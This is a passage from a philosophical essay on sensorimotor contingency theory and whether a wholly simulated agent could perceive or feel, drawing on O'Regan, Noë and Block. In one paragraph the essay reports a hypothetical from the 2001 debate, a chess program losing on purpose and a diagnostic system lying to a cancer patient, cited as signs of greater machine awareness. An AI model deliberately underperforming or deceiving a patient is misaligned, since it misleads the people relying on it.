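# Sensorimotor contingency theory and agents whose world is simulated

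## What the sensorimotor theory says, and what a simulated loop is

Sensorimotor contingency theory is an account of perception in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. The theory holds that seeing, hearing and touching are things a perceiver does. On this view, seeing is exploring one's surroundings with a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as one moves, and sensations differ because those patterns of change differ. The experimental psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë set out the theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published their article with commentaries from other researchers and a reply by O'Regan and Noë.

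O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued against the assumption that the brain produces experience by building an inner representation of the scene and activating it. They thought this did not explain why brain activity produces experience. Even if neuroscientists found a rhythm of firing in some brain area that matched conscious seeing perfectly, we would still want to know why that rhythm produces experience when rhythms elsewhere in nature produce none. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller had explained the difference between seeing and hearing by the nerve pathways involved, and O'Regan and Noë similarly objected that this does not explain why activity in one bundle of nerves is visual.

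The sensorimotor theory explains perception mainly by the relation between acting and sensing, and much less by the tissue that carries the signals. This makes it relevant to agents with no physical body. A program can compute what a simulated camera would receive after a simulated head turns, so an agent that exists only in software can have a relation between acting and sensing. Whether such an agent perceives anything depends on what else, if anything, the theory requires.

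### Sensorimotor laws

O'Regan and Noë introduce their central idea with a story about engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the cable, so the lights and dials on the control panel stop making sense and the levers move the wrong parts. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons, watching how the panel changes, and working out from the pattern which lever turns the vessel and which lights belong to the cameras. The brain is in a similar position, since nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from an eye or an ear. Vision differs from the other senses in the structure of the rules by which input changes with movement.

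Those rules, called sensorimotor contingencies or sensorimotor laws, are the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. O'Regan, Myin and Noë credit the term "sensorimotor contingency" to the neuroscientist Donald MacKay in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness* (2005).

MacKay also gave the example of a blind person holding a bottle with a still hand. The receptors in the skin adapt, so the glass soon provides very little stimulation, and even the sense of its temperature fades. Yet the person still feels a bottle in the hand. MacKay's explanation was that the brain is tuned to what would happen if the hand moved. Sliding it slightly would bring the smooth drag of glass, moving it up would close the fingers on the narrower neck, and moving it down would bring the rough edge of the paper label. O'Regan and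 Noë apply this idea to sight. Someone who sees the bottle grasps how the visual input would change if their eyes moved to the neck or the label. A pitcher looks different from a bottle partly because turning the pitcher makes its handle disappear behind the body and come back.

In vision, geometry fixes many of these laws. When the eye rotates, the image shifts and distorts across the retina, depending on the size of the movement, the curve of the eyeball and the optics. A straight horizontal line traces a great arc on the inside of the eye when the person looks directly at it, and a different, smaller arc when they look above it. The image flows outwards when the body moves forward and contracts when the body moves back. A blink makes the image uniform. Hearing follows different rules. Blinking doesn't affect it, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears, and approaching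 a source makes the sound louder while its pitch stays roughly the same.

All of these are apparatus-related laws, which the sense organ and the way it moves determine, whatever the perceiver is looking at. Object-related laws come from the thing sensed. For example, a coin's outline narrows to an ellipse as the coin turns, and the hidden side of a box comes into view as one walks round it. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions it would undergo under movement. The set is infinite, but they hold that the brain can extract laws from it.

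Their neatest example is a straight line of unlimited length. If the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay on it and the stimulation does not change. This would remain true even if someone scrambled the optic nerve or corrugated the retina, because the invariance comes from the line and does not depend on how the brain encodes it. The same holds for a simulated camera, which outputs an array of numbers instead of nerve impulses. If the camera pans along such a line, the array does not change.

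O'Regan and Noë concede that their division of the laws is "somewhat artificial". An object, for example, shows only one face at a time both because the eye works from a single point of view and because the object has sides. But they think a learner would pick up apparatus-related laws first. They suggest that a neural network connected to an eye-like input device and a muscle-like eye-mover would begin with the rules that hold in any reasonably rich environment, whatever objects are in it. This learning would also let the network distinguish the parts of its environment it can systematically control from those it can't, which they are willing to call a notion of "self".

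### What seeing requires

To see, an animal must be exploring its environment in a way that both kinds of law govern, and it must be exercising its mastery of those laws. O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with a missile guidance system. When the missile turns left, the image of the target aeroplane shifts right in its sights, and when the missile slows, the image shrinks by a predictable amount. A working system adjusts to these changes and stays on the target. A broken one may still have a good camera and register every image, but it has lost its mastery of tracking because it doesn't use the images properly. A working system can be tracking a plane even when the plane is out of view, provided it can bring the plane back into view by changing course. Similarly, O'Regan and Noë say that a person continues to see while their eyes jump, even though the image on the retina is smeared.

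O'Regan and Noë add that it makes sense to speak of mastery only relative to a system's purpose and habitual setting. If the same guidance system were installed in a fun-fair ride, the scary lunges and hard braking that would spoil a pursuit would become the right behaviour, so mastery might involve a different set of laws. They remark that even the broken system has a kind of ineffectual mastery. It follows that one cannot tell whether a mechanism has mastery just by inspecting its parts. It also seems to follow, though O'Regan and Noë do not discuss the case, that if an agent has learned everything it can do inside a simulation, then the simulation is its habitual setting, and clumsiness in a real kitchen would not count against its mastery in the simulation, although its purpose is harder to identify.

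This mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface distorts as the eye moves over it, but people notice when the laws change, for instance when they put on glasses with a new prescription or look into a fish tank. The perceiver must also be exercising the mastery at the time. A guidance system may store programs for many kinds of aircraft, but only the program it is running for the plane ahead affects what it is tracking. Similarly, a person retains the laws of many things seen in the past, and sees the thing whose laws they are currently using.

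O'Regan and Noë require a perceiver to know how movement would affect the input, but in their reply to the commentators they deny that action is necessary for experience. They therefore allow that a paralysed person can see, provided the person once had some kind of control over visual input.

O'Regan and Noë say that awareness requires more than exercising mastery of the relevant laws. A creature, "or a machine for that matter", must also use that exercise in thought and planning. For example, a driver deep in conversation may not notice that the car in front is red, even though the driver's brain is tuned to the road, the sky and the red car, and the driver steers accordingly. O'Regan and Noë say this driver is no different from an automatic pilot with respect to the car's colour. The driver becomes aware of the colour on thinking about it, mentioning it, or letting it influence a decision.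 O'Regan later developed this condition for awareness under the name of cognitive access.

In a note to the article, O'Regan and Noë add that awareness comes in degrees, and that machines have it to precisely the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. They thought the machines of 2001 had little, partly because they lacked planning and partly because their interactions with their environment lacked variety. They would attribute more awareness to a chess program that lost on purpose to avoid upsetting a child, or to a diagnostic system that could lie to a cancer patient about his condition. Both examples involve tact, which is much more demanding than homing in on an aeroplane.

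### One cycle of a simulated loop

In a simulated loop, software replaces both the agent's body and everything around it. For example, the agent might be a simulated robot arm with a camera, facing a simulated bottle. A trained function, called a policy, turns the agent's sensory input and any memory it has into its next movement command.

The cycle begins with that command, typically a list of numbers that sets the torque at each joint. The command goes to a physics engine, the software that computes, step by step, how simulated bodies move and touch. In MuJoCo, a physics engine used in robotics, the default way to deliver the command is a control callback, a function that the engine calls as it runs. The engine uses the command and the current position and velocity of everything in the scene to compute where everything will be a moment later, including whether the fingers have met the bottle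 and how hard they push on each other. Each step covers only a short time, such as 0.005 seconds in JuliaHub's *Getting Started*, a tutorial that runs a simulated humanoid from the Julia programming language. The tutorial's run of 100 steps therefore covers half a second of simulated time.

For the agent's next sensory input, a program can take the joint readings directly from the updated state, but the image has to be computed. One component of MuJoCo lists the geometric shapes in the current scene, and another, the renderer, uses the list to compute the image that a camera at the position of the agent's eye would receive. Users can replace this renderer with a more advanced one. The policy takes in the image and the joint readings and issues its next command, and the cycle starts again.

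The loop is compact enough to write down. Let *s* be the state of the scene, *a* the command and *o* the sensory input:

- the physics engine computes the new state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*);
- the renderer and the joint sensors compute the new input, *o′* = *g*(*s′*);
- the policy computes the next command, *a′* = *π*(*o′*, *m*), where *m* is whatever memory it keeps.

A sensorimotor law is then a regularity in how *o′* depends on *a*, that is, in *g*(*f*(*s*, *a*)). The code doesn't have to state this law explicitly. For example, the image expands as the camera advances because the renderer projects the scene again from each new camera position, not because a programmer wrote a rule for expansion. Such laws may agree more or less closely with real optics and mechanics.

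A simulated loop can also run without an agent controlling the body. If a programmer supplies no control signals, MuJoCo computes only the passive dynamics, and the body falls or swings as gravity and its joints determine. The humanoid in the tutorial receives random torques as commands, and its joint positions change lawfully with them. MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, so the same starting state and the same commands give the same result every time. But the commands do not depend on the readings, and nothing in the loop has mastered the laws that relate the two.

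The loop begins to resemble the working missile only when a policy uses what comes back to choose its next action. O'Regan and Noë similarly argue that two systems with the same input-output relations must have the same experience only if they also have the same mastery of those relations. They were answering the philosopher Ned Block, who had read them as saying that the same input-output relations were enough. Someone who has just put on reversing goggles receives the same input for the same movements as someone long adapted to them, but has a different experience.

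### Virtual reality, trained robots and simulated agents

The sensorimotor theory distinguishes cases that discussions of perception in simulation often conflate. A person in virtual reality sees a picture computed by software, but explores it with an ordinary body, moving their eyes and turning their neck, and has years of practice with ordinary sensorimotor laws. They can also report what the experience is like. Virtual reality is therefore a useful source of evidence about artificial laws, but a poor model of an agent that has no body outside the computer.

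A physical robot may have learned its skills in simulation. In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a policy in a physics engine and then load it into the robot. Hello Robot, for example, offers a simulated version of its Stretch robot, with simulated camera feeds, that developers can use for machine learning. When a policy runs on the physical robot, real light reaches the camera and real friction resists the wheels. The simulation is then part of the robot's past.

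For an agent that exists only in simulation, the arm, the camera and the bottle are all entries in the state that the physics engine updates, and nothing outside the computer moves when the agent moves. In the set-up that Hello Robot documents in *using mujoco simulator with stretch*, the simulator runs as a separate process and exchanges commands and sensory data with the control program. For machine learning, the company recommends running the simulator "headless", without a viewing window.

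The case at issue is the wholly simulated agent. It differs from the trained robot in what currently responds to its commands, even though the same policy could drive a simulated arm in the morning and a steel one in the afternoon. This difference bears on mastery because O'Regan and Noë state their condition on it in the present tense.

The machines in the 2001 exchange, which include a missile, a robot and a laptop, are all physical, so applying the theory to a wholly simulated agent is an inference from what O'Regan and Noë wrote. Their text supports arguments both for and against applying it. They agree with functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, that "it is the input/output relations that matter" and that the intrinsic qualities of neural material do not. By that standard, a simulated loop that returned the right input after every command would seem to lack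 nothing the theory requires. But the remark is about what the perceiver is made of, and O'Regan and Noë do not say in that passage that the material of the perceiver's surroundings is equally unimportant.

Elsewhere O'Regan and Noë compared seeing to dancing with a partner. Activity in the dancer's brain is necessary for the dance but not sufficient, because the partner has to supply the shifts of weight and the rebounds. Seeing likewise involves action and reaction by the environment. They also refused to credit a laptop with sight. Block had objected that the sensorimotor laws of a paralysed and almost blind person are simple enough to program into a laptop, which plainly would not have that person's experience. They replied that programming the laws into a machine does not give it mastery of them, and that it is hard to understand how a machine without a body could have the know-how.

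A simulated agent differs somewhat from Block's laptop. The laws need not be stored in it as data, since they hold between its commands and the input it gets back, and it has a kind of body within the simulation. The theory plainly requires that certain laws hold between action and sensation, and that the agent has mastered them. The 2001 text does not settle whether those laws must arise from particular things, such as light, matter and a body with weight, or whether anything that makes them hold is enough, including a physics engine and a simulated body.

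## O'Regan's view: a machine that interacts in the right way would feel

After 2001 O'Regan kept developing the theory, with colleagues and in his own book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011), and he applied it to machines with few reservations. Around the time the book came out, Verschure asked him in an episode of the Convergent Science Network podcast, *Kevin O'Regan on consciousness and qualia*, whether the robot from the *Terminator* films would feel pain in a scene where it ends up in a boiling vat. O'Regan said it would. In his view, a robot has a feel once it behaves in the way that we call having a feel, so engineers don't have to build in anything extra.

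"Feel" here means what philosophers call qualia, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. O'Regan thinks feel is a way of interacting with the world, and machines can interact with the world too. He thinks the usual question of how a physical system could produce feel is a bad one, because feel isn't something that gets produced.

### The comparison with life

Verschure pointed out that this risks making the answer true by definition. O'Regan agreed, calling his redefinition a scientific trick, and said that biologists had already done the same with life. At the start of the twentieth century, vitalists thought that organisms were alive because a vital spirit animated them. Biologists gradually stopped looking for the spirit and came to use "life" to mean what certain organisms do, such as reproducing, metabolising and moving. Whether a virus is alive then became a question of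 how to define the word.

In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* (2014), O'Regan adds that the change of definition made the science easier. It split one large mystery into smaller problems about how organisms interact with their environments, which ordinary physics and chemistry could deal with. He wants to split up the problem of consciousness in the same way. He calls searching the brain for something that generates feel a category mistake, a term he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. The brain enables a person to squeeze a sponge and register how it gives way, but no part of the brain generates softness.

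He also thinks that descriptions of interaction explain things that descriptions of neurons can't. Softness and hardness lie on a single scale, from things that give way under pressure to things that don't, so it is clear why a sponge feels soft and a plate feels hard. If some neurons fired weakly for soft things and strongly for hard ones, we could still ask why it wasn't the other way round. O'Regan and Noë made a similar objection to neural explanations in 2001.

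Once biologists had explained reproduction, metabolism and other living processes, few people thought that anything about life was left to explain. The comparison with life works only if the same would be true of feel once we had explained how a creature interacts with the world. But philosophers who press the "hard problem" of why physical processes should feel like anything think that one could explain everything a creature does when it is injured and still not have explained why it hurts. O'Regan explains this resistance psychologically. He writes that people once felt threatened by the idea that life might be a chemical process, and now feel threatened by the idea that feel might be a way of interacting, because machines could then have it. He suspects that even roboticists and AI researchers unknowingly keep the notion of consciousness vague to protect "our last bastion of humanity".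 In the Convergent Science Network interview, he says it would be "sort of racist" to deny feel to agents that interact with the world much as we do.

This diagnosis may be right about some critics, but a person's motive for holding a belief isn't evidence that the belief is false. O'Regan could also have a motive for his view. He told Cordelia Erickson-Davis, who interviewed him for the ALIUS Bulletin (2018), that he had wanted to make a machine that thinks since he was a child.

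The comparison also leaves open whether a simulated organism would be alive. In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), a written debate between the two men, O'Regan remarks that we can imagine living things made of different materials from ours. That supports the case for machines in general. But suppose a programmer writes simulated organisms that feed on simulated nutrients and reproduce. Someone who defines life by what organisms do could count them as alive, or could say that they only model living things and don't metabolise anything themselves. O'Regan's remark is compatible with both answers, and the same question arises about whether simulated agents feel.

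### Sensory presence in a simulated loop

In O'Regan's full account, sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of an experience, and cognitive access makes the agent conscious of that quality. Someone washing dishes while talking to a friend interacts with the sponge according to the laws of softness the whole time, but isn't conscious of the softness until they attend to it.

Squeezing a sponge feels vivid in a way that thinking about squeezing one does not. O'Regan calls this vividness sensory presence and counts it as part of an experience's quality, along with softness or redness. He explains it by three facts about sensory interaction: bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) earlier called bodiliness "corporality" and grabbiness "alerting capacity" in *Sensory consciousness explained*. O'Regan means all three as objective facts, so we can ask whether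 a simulated loop could have each one. The answers are inferred from his definitions, since he applies them to people and robots.

Bodiliness is the fact that moving the body immediately changes the sensory input. Thinking about a sponge, by contrast, doesn't change the signals from a person's fingertips. In a simulated loop, turning the simulated head changes the image the agent receives, so any simulated body that carries its own sensors has bodiliness in this sense. Even the humanoid that moves under random torques has it, although no agent controls that body.

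O'Regan has said that the movements in his theory can't be "virtual", but this doesn't settle whether a simulated head's movements count. He was answering Verschure, who had asked about shifts of attention across a scene while the eyes stay still. Such shifts don't change the stimulation of the eye, whereas turning a simulated head changes what the simulated camera receives. O'Regan's reason was that sensory perception involves real motion, so someone who thinks that only physical things move could still use his answer to exclude simulated agents.

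Insubordinateness is the fact that sensory input can also change without the perceiver's doing. A mouse runs across the floor, and the image on the retina changes although the eyes haven't moved. O'Regan uses this to explain why we don't feel the position of our limbs in the way we feel a touch. The signals from muscles and joints change whenever we move, so they have plenty of bodiliness, but he thinks that our own voluntary movements determine them completely. (This seems too strong, as someone else can lift my arm.)

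A physics engine also moves objects that the agent has never touched, so a simulated ball can roll past the camera while the agent keeps still. O'Regan links insubordinateness with unpredictability. Although engines such as MuJoCo are deterministic, the ball's motion can be unpredictable to a policy that receives only camera images and joint readings, even if someone with access to the whole program could have predicted it. How insubordinate the world is depends on what the programmer puts in it, and a scene that contains an arm, a table and a block will rarely change by itself.

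Grabbiness is the tendency of a sudden change in sensory input to seize attention. Someone who is feeling a sponge and touches a pin will stop thinking about whatever they had in mind. O'Regan says that sensory systems are wired to interrupt cognitive processing, and he considers grabbiness the most important of the three marks. A sudden drop in blood glucose may make a person faint, but it doesn't draw their attention to itself the way a flash of light does. He also accepts that some thoughts are grabby. People begin to say that an obsessive thought has a feel when they can't turn away from it.

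Grabbiness depends on how the agent is built, and adding detail to the simulated world cannot supply it. The physics engine can register a sharp, sudden force on a simulated fingertip, but for that input to be grabby, the agent would need to be planning or reasoning about something, and the input would have to be able to take over the resources it was using. A policy that only turns each input into the next command has no ongoing thought to interrupt.

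Later in the interview, Verschure described a humanoid robot in his laboratory that could find objects, squeeze them, read the pressure on its fingertips and classify them as hard or soft. O'Regan said that it lacked grabbiness. If a needle pricked its finger, he said, the prick would have to capture its cognitive resources. Verschure replied that an exception detector would do this and asked whether the robot would then have feel, and O'Regan said yes. The same detector could run just as well in an agent with a simulated hand, so if this were all O'Regan required, a programmer could meet his conditions on the agent itself fairly easily.

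### The dishwashing robot

In the 2014 paper, O'Regan requires a good deal more. His first, modest proposal is that a person is conscious of a sponge's softness when their current rational behaviour makes use of the fact that their brain is exercising its mastery of the laws of softness. Rational behaviour here includes deciding, planning and speaking.

He then finds two counterexamples. A person absorbed in a television programme can still pick up the sponge to wipe the plate, rather than the plate to wipe the sponge. They make rational use of the sponge's softness, but we wouldn't ordinarily say they were conscious of it. A dishwashing robot could do the same by detecting that sponges are soft and dishes are hard, and we wouldn't say it was conscious of the softness either.

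The robot would have to know that it was using the softness. O'Regan doesn't think it would be enough for the robot to display a message saying so, because the dishwashing routine could produce that message automatically. He wants evidence that the robot knows what it is doing in a wider context. It should be able to turn its attention from the softness to the temperature of the water or the size of the plates, and to things outside the task, such as the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It might also have attitudes to its situation, such as thinking that there are more dishes than usual today or that it might be more pleasant to read a book.

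The robot doesn't have to think about all of these at once. O'Regan calls them the "fringe" of awareness, facts that the agent isn't attending to but could. He calls this broader capacity higher order cognitive access. In his book he described it as cognitive access to one's own cognitive access, but he found that repeating the phrase led to misunderstandings, because the two levels differ in how cognitive they are.

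Access in this sense seems to give the robot knowledge about the sponge, but knowing that a sponge is soft is different from feeling its softness. O'Regan uses the fringe to answer this problem. Someone who reads that a sponge is soft has access only to that fact. Someone who squeezes it can also attend to the fact that the information comes through touch, that it comes through these fingers, that their own movements are changing it, and that something might prick them at any moment. The interaction also partly controls their attention. O'Regan claims that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than potential access to all these facts.

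This is hard to reconcile with what he told Verschure. The humanoid with an exception detector had a classifier for hard and soft objects, which is roughly what the dishwashing robot has, and nothing in Verschure's description suggests that it could notice the television or wish it were reading. O'Regan may have meant that the humanoid would have a feel without being conscious of it, though he had said earlier in the same interview that a person experiences softness only if they attend to what they are doing. The 2014 paper is more careful, and the humanoid would not meet its standard.

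For a simulated agent, the fringe also depends on the simulated world. An agent whose world contains only a sponge, a sink and a stack of plates has little to attend to besides the washing-up. A programmer would have to add something like the television and the tired limbs, and the agent would need some reason to care about them. Programming the agent to print comments about them wouldn't help, because O'Regan's reason for dismissing the message about softness would apply to those comments too.

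### Thermostats, missiles and plants

O'Regan could have avoided these demands by saying that sensorimotor interaction is enough for feel. He didn't, because too many things interact in this way. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses. O'Regan also lists missile guidance systems, which he and Noë had used to explain mastery. Plants respond to light, and the digestive and immune systems respond to what enters the body. O'Regan says that one could describe all of these as exercising sensorimotor laws, "but surely they do not feel anything".

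O'Regan concludes that people who tie feel to flexibility and complexity are really looking for cognitive access. One might say that the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with its fixed number of cells and well-defined neural pathways, perhaps has no feel, while a frog or a mouse has some because it can learn. O'Regan asks why learning or complexity should make this difference. Economies and evolutionary processes are also flexible and complex, and presumably they feel nothing. Appealing to special brain systems for emotion or arousal would still leave open how those systems create feel, which is the kind of question the theory was supposed to eliminate.

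O'Regan suspects people of chauvinism when they are reluctant to say that a robot feels, yet he treats his own reluctance to say that a thermostat feels as obviously right. If he appeals to what we ordinarily mean by "conscious", he needs ordinary usage to count against thermostats but not against robots, since people don't ordinarily call either conscious. His best defence is probably that the dishwashing example gives a reason to treat them differently, because a robot with a rich enough fringe would be doing what we do when we are conscious of something, and a thermostat isn't.

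If O'Regan is right about thermostats, many simulated agents don't feel either. A policy that has learned only to keep a simulated pole upright, or to reach for a simulated block, would be like the missile. Putting the same policy in a physical robot wouldn't make it feel, because it would still lack access.

### A self

O'Regan also holds that an agent must have a notion of self to be conscious of a feel, and that this self must have cognitive access to the fact that it is exercising the relevant sensorimotor laws (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010, *How to Make a Robot that Feels*). *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels* (O'Regan, 2012) treats access and the self as what remains to be explained once the sensorimotor approach has dealt with feel. O'Regan says there that both are "undoubtedly very difficult" to build into robots but "not logically impossible".

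This self involves more than distinguishing what one can control from what one can't, which O'Regan and Noë had said a simple network might learn to do. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview, O'Regan illustrates it with a series of creatures that runs from a fly through a mouse, a cat, a dog and a child to an adult. The fly is presumably just a biological machine reacting to its surroundings. The adult knows that they are reacting, who "they" are and why they are reacting, and knows that they know it. O'Regan finds nothing mysterious in this self-knowledge and expects his smartphone to have it in the next few decades.

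Since this kind of self consists of cognitive capacities, a simulated agent could have one if a physical robot could. In the piece with Arrabales, O'Regan says that "computational processes available to AI and robotics" can account for such capacities. The smartphone example also suggests that one part of his account can be present largely without the other, since a phone with a self but hardly any body might know a great deal about its own states while having few sensory qualities to be conscious of.

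### Two objections to cognitive access

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin want to drop cognitive access and keep the sensorimotor laws. They defend radical enactivism, the view that basic forms of mind consist in interaction with the world and involve no internal representations. They think O'Regan's appeal to access brings back the intellectualist picture that the sensorimotor theory was meant to replace. Myin had himself written about the theory with O'Regan and helped him with the 2014 paper.

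O'Regan doesn't insist that access involves representations. He is happy for radical enactivists to describe it as another kind of interaction, and to treat higher and lower access as two ends of a continuum. But he thinks something must separate the person attending to the sponge from the person watching television. Without it, he says, we would have only the kind of interaction a thermostat has. A defender of Hutto and Myin could answer that the person washing dishes feels the sponge faintly even while talking, as a newborn baby or a frog feels its surroundings. O'Regan denies that there is any such basic, "organismic" feel.

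Block's objection is that access brings consciousness in unexplained. To grasp a sensorimotor law, he argues, one has to think of its inputs and outputs in some way or other. A machine or an alien might think of human inputs and outputs in a way that involved no experience at all, and then its grasp of the law would not explain experience. If the way of thinking is itself an experience, for example a mental image, then O'Regan has assumed what he set out to explain. (Block has a separate objection about which of the many laws count.)

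O'Regan replies that the quality of an experience lies in actually squeezing the sponge, not in thinking about the laws. Access only determines whether the person is conscious of that quality, and of which aspects. A Martian could study the laws of red as humans encounter them, but its brain couldn't be tuned to those laws, because its eyes and muscles wouldn't support them. If engineers gave it devices that recreated the human laws through its own senses, it might start to have experiences like ours. A simulated agent would likewise need a simulated camera and a way to move it, since giving it a description of the laws would achieve nothing.

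This answers Block's charge as he stated it, but it raises the question of why the squeezing and access should feel like something together. The squeezing alone doesn't feel like anything, if the thermostat argument is right, and access alone is only a kind of knowledge. O'Regan answers that having both is what we mean by feeling, just as reproducing and metabolising are part of what we mean by living. That will satisfy readers who were convinced by the comparison with life, but others will think Block's question still stands.

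### The cost for infants and animals

O'Regan accepts that if being conscious of something takes higher order access, then children have less consciousness than adults, and newborn babies and animals have even less. He writes that they don't consciously experience pain in the way that human adults do, "if at all". By this standard, a sophisticated robot might one day count as conscious, even though a newborn baby has very little consciousness or none.

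He responds by separating consciousness from ethics. Because consciousness comes in degrees, he thinks we can't use it to decide whether to give babies anaesthetics or what rights animals should have, and we must find other reasons for our practices. In the ALIUS Bulletin interview he goes further, saying ethics is a matter of social agreement. Societies have denied rights to slaves and women, who were perfectly conscious, so he regards appeals to a scientific test of consciousness as hypocritical.

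The history O'Regan cites shows that people have ignored consciousness when it suited them, but it doesn't follow that consciousness is irrelevant to how we should treat others. He also defends the requirement of cognitive access by appealing to what people normally mean, but people normally mean it literally when they say that a crying baby is in pain. If his definition conflicts with that usage, that is at least a reason to doubt that access is necessary for feel. If access isn't necessary, the conditions for feel become easier for simulated agents to meet, but also for thermostats.

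### From robots to simulated agents

O'Regan's remarks about machines concern robots and other devices that sense the physical world. The Convergent Science Network and ALIUS Bulletin interviews contain no remark about agents that exist only in a simulation, and the abstract of the 2012 paper on building a conscious robot speaks of "non-biological machines" without mentioning simulated ones. One can, however, construct an argument from what he does say:

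1. Sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of an experience.
2. Bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness give the experience its sensory presence.
3. An agent is conscious of the experience when it has a notion of self and higher order cognitive access to what it is doing.
4. None of this requires the agent to be made of biological material.
5. In a simulated loop, laws can hold between an agent's commands and its input, the three marks can be present, and the agent can have access and a self.
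6. Therefore a wholly simulated agent could consciously feel.

The first four premises are O'Regan's. He supports the fourth by describing softness as an abstraction that applies whichever fingers or muscles a person uses, and would apply equally to a robot with a mechanical gripper. The fifth is an inference, and it presents most of the difficulty because O'Regan's gripper is still closing on a physical sponge. Someone could agree that the hand may be made of anything and still think the thing it squeezes has to be physical.

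O'Regan comes closest to addressing this in his debate with Block. Block imagined a brain in a vat that had the same activity as his own brain but had never belonged to a body, and he said that O'Regan was committed to saying it would have the same experiences. He thought this showed that O'Regan had abandoned the sensorimotor theory for a theory about brain states. O'Regan agreed that a person with such a brain would experience red, provided that the vat gave the brain "the perfect illusion of a real physical environment" and that the brain had completely encoded the person's past, including their experience of seeing red things. But he denied that the brain state itself was the experience. He said that such states usually enable a person to interact with the world, and he described the vat, along with dreams and hallucinations, as a pathological case in which the person takes their situation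 for a real interaction.

This concession helps the argument because it allows experience without present contact with a physical scene. It seems to allow experience without past contact too, since O'Regan asks only that the brain encode a history and doesn't dispute Block's suggestion that the brain never had a body. A simulated agent may have a real history of learning how its input changes as its simulated body moves. In his comment for Arrabales and O'Regan, he says that a perceiver who isn't moving must assume that the usual laws apply, even if the assumption is false, as in a dream. For a simulated agent the assumption could be true, because the laws do hold between its commands and its input.

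But the vat contains a human brain, whose states are already those of someone who can see. The concession doesn't show that a trained policy could have states of the relevant kind. The word "illusion" may also imply that experience in the vat depends on its resemblance to ordinary interaction with physical things. If so, a simulated agent that has never had such interaction may have nothing for its situation to resemble.

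O'Regan's usual wording also counts against the argument. In the 2014 paper he says that quality consists in laws "concerning the interaction with the world", and that the three marks prove that an interaction with the outside world is occurring. In his opening statement to Block he says they indicate an engagement with "the real world" through "the real senses". Taken literally, these phrases seem to exclude an agent whose surroundings are entries in a program's memory.

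It isn't clear that he meant them to do that. In each of these passages he contrasts perception with something inside the perceiver, such as thinking, imagining or remembering, and in none does he contrast a physical world with a computed one. When he explains what makes an interaction real, he tends to describe how it behaves. He told Verschure that you can find out whether you are dreaming by trying to turn on the light, and that if it comes on you are probably awake. The light would also come on in a competent simulation. The simulated agent therefore has a real interaction if behaving in this way is all O'Regan means by one, but such tests would mislead it if they are only evidence of a physical world.

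## Noë's view: perceiving takes engagement with an environment and concerns of one's own

Noë has also kept working on the theory, but he is much less willing than O'Regan to apply it to machines. He holds that perceptual experience is access to things that are there, so a perceiver's body and surroundings may be part of the experience as well as causes of it. He later adds that a perceiver must have concerns, meaning that things matter to it. A simulated agent might have access to its surroundings without caring about anything in them, so the two requirements need separate tests. Noë writes about people, animals and computers, so applying his views to simulated agents is again an inference.

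### Access to things that are there

Noë set out his own version of the theory in *Action in Perception* (2004). In his summary, *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he takes touch as the model for every sense. A blind person tapping their way through a cluttered room perceives the space gradually, by probing and moving. Noë thinks sight works in the same way, although we tend to imagine it as taking a photograph. If it were like that, movement would matter only for getting the camera to the right spot, and the picture would be the same however the camera got there. Noë thinks moving and seeing can't be separated in this way, and that the mastery he and O'Regan had described is part of the ability to perceive, not just an aid to it.

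Noë's evidence includes operations to restore sight to people blind from birth. The patients couldn't see normally when the bandages came off, which suggests that seeing requires more than good input. One of them, known as S.B., heard a voice, turned towards it and saw a blur, which he took to be a face because he knew that voices come from faces. About a month later, he still didn't look round a room when he sat down in it. Noë calls this experiential blindness: the patient has visual sensations but doesn't grasp how they would change with movement. One objection is that years without sight could have stunted the visual system and made the sensations themselves abnormal, and Noë grants that this has "some force". If he is nevertheless right, a camera isn't enough to give a simulated agent sight. An untrained policy that received detailed images from a renderer would be in roughly S.B.'s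 position.

Noë thinks that skilled perceivers gain access to their surroundings. In *The enactive approach* (2021), he gives the example of seeing a tomato. You have a visual sense of its far side, and even of the space behind your head, though no light from either reaches your eyes. Noë's explanation resembles MacKay's account of the bottle in the still hand. You know you could bring the missing parts into view, and their presence consists in being available to you in this way. Many psychologists would instead say that the brain fills in the missing parts. The picture in the eye matters much less on Noë's account. In a second summary of his 2004 book, also called *Précis of Action In Perception*, he compares this picture to the reflections on the moist surface of the eye, which are side effects of seeing.

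A physics engine provides a similar structure. The scene's state includes the far side of the simulated bottle even when the renderer isn't drawing it, and the agent can bring that side into view by moving its camera. At any moment, the agent senses only a small part of what it could sense. This doesn't settle whether an entry in a computer's memory is "there" in the sense Noë needs.

Noë also writes, "To perceive like us… you must have a body like ours" (quoted in Thompson and Cosmelli's 2012 paper *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*). His reason is that only a creature with such a body could have our skills, and he is talking about perceiving as we do, which leaves room for other kinds of perceiving. A simulated body with two cameras on a flexible neck might support more of our visual skills than a wheeled physical robot with one fixed camera. The requirement is therefore at least partly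 about what the body can do, and Noë's argument for it doesn't by itself require the body to be physical.

### Block on causes and constituents

If experience is access to one's surroundings, those surroundings could be part of the experience. Noë develops this idea in *Experience without the head* (2006), which starts from the "active externalism" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argued that the environment can drive a cognitive process and so be part of it. For example, someone who navigates with a map may be using the map as part of their thinking. Noë argues that the boundary between the mind and the rest of the world needn't be the skull.

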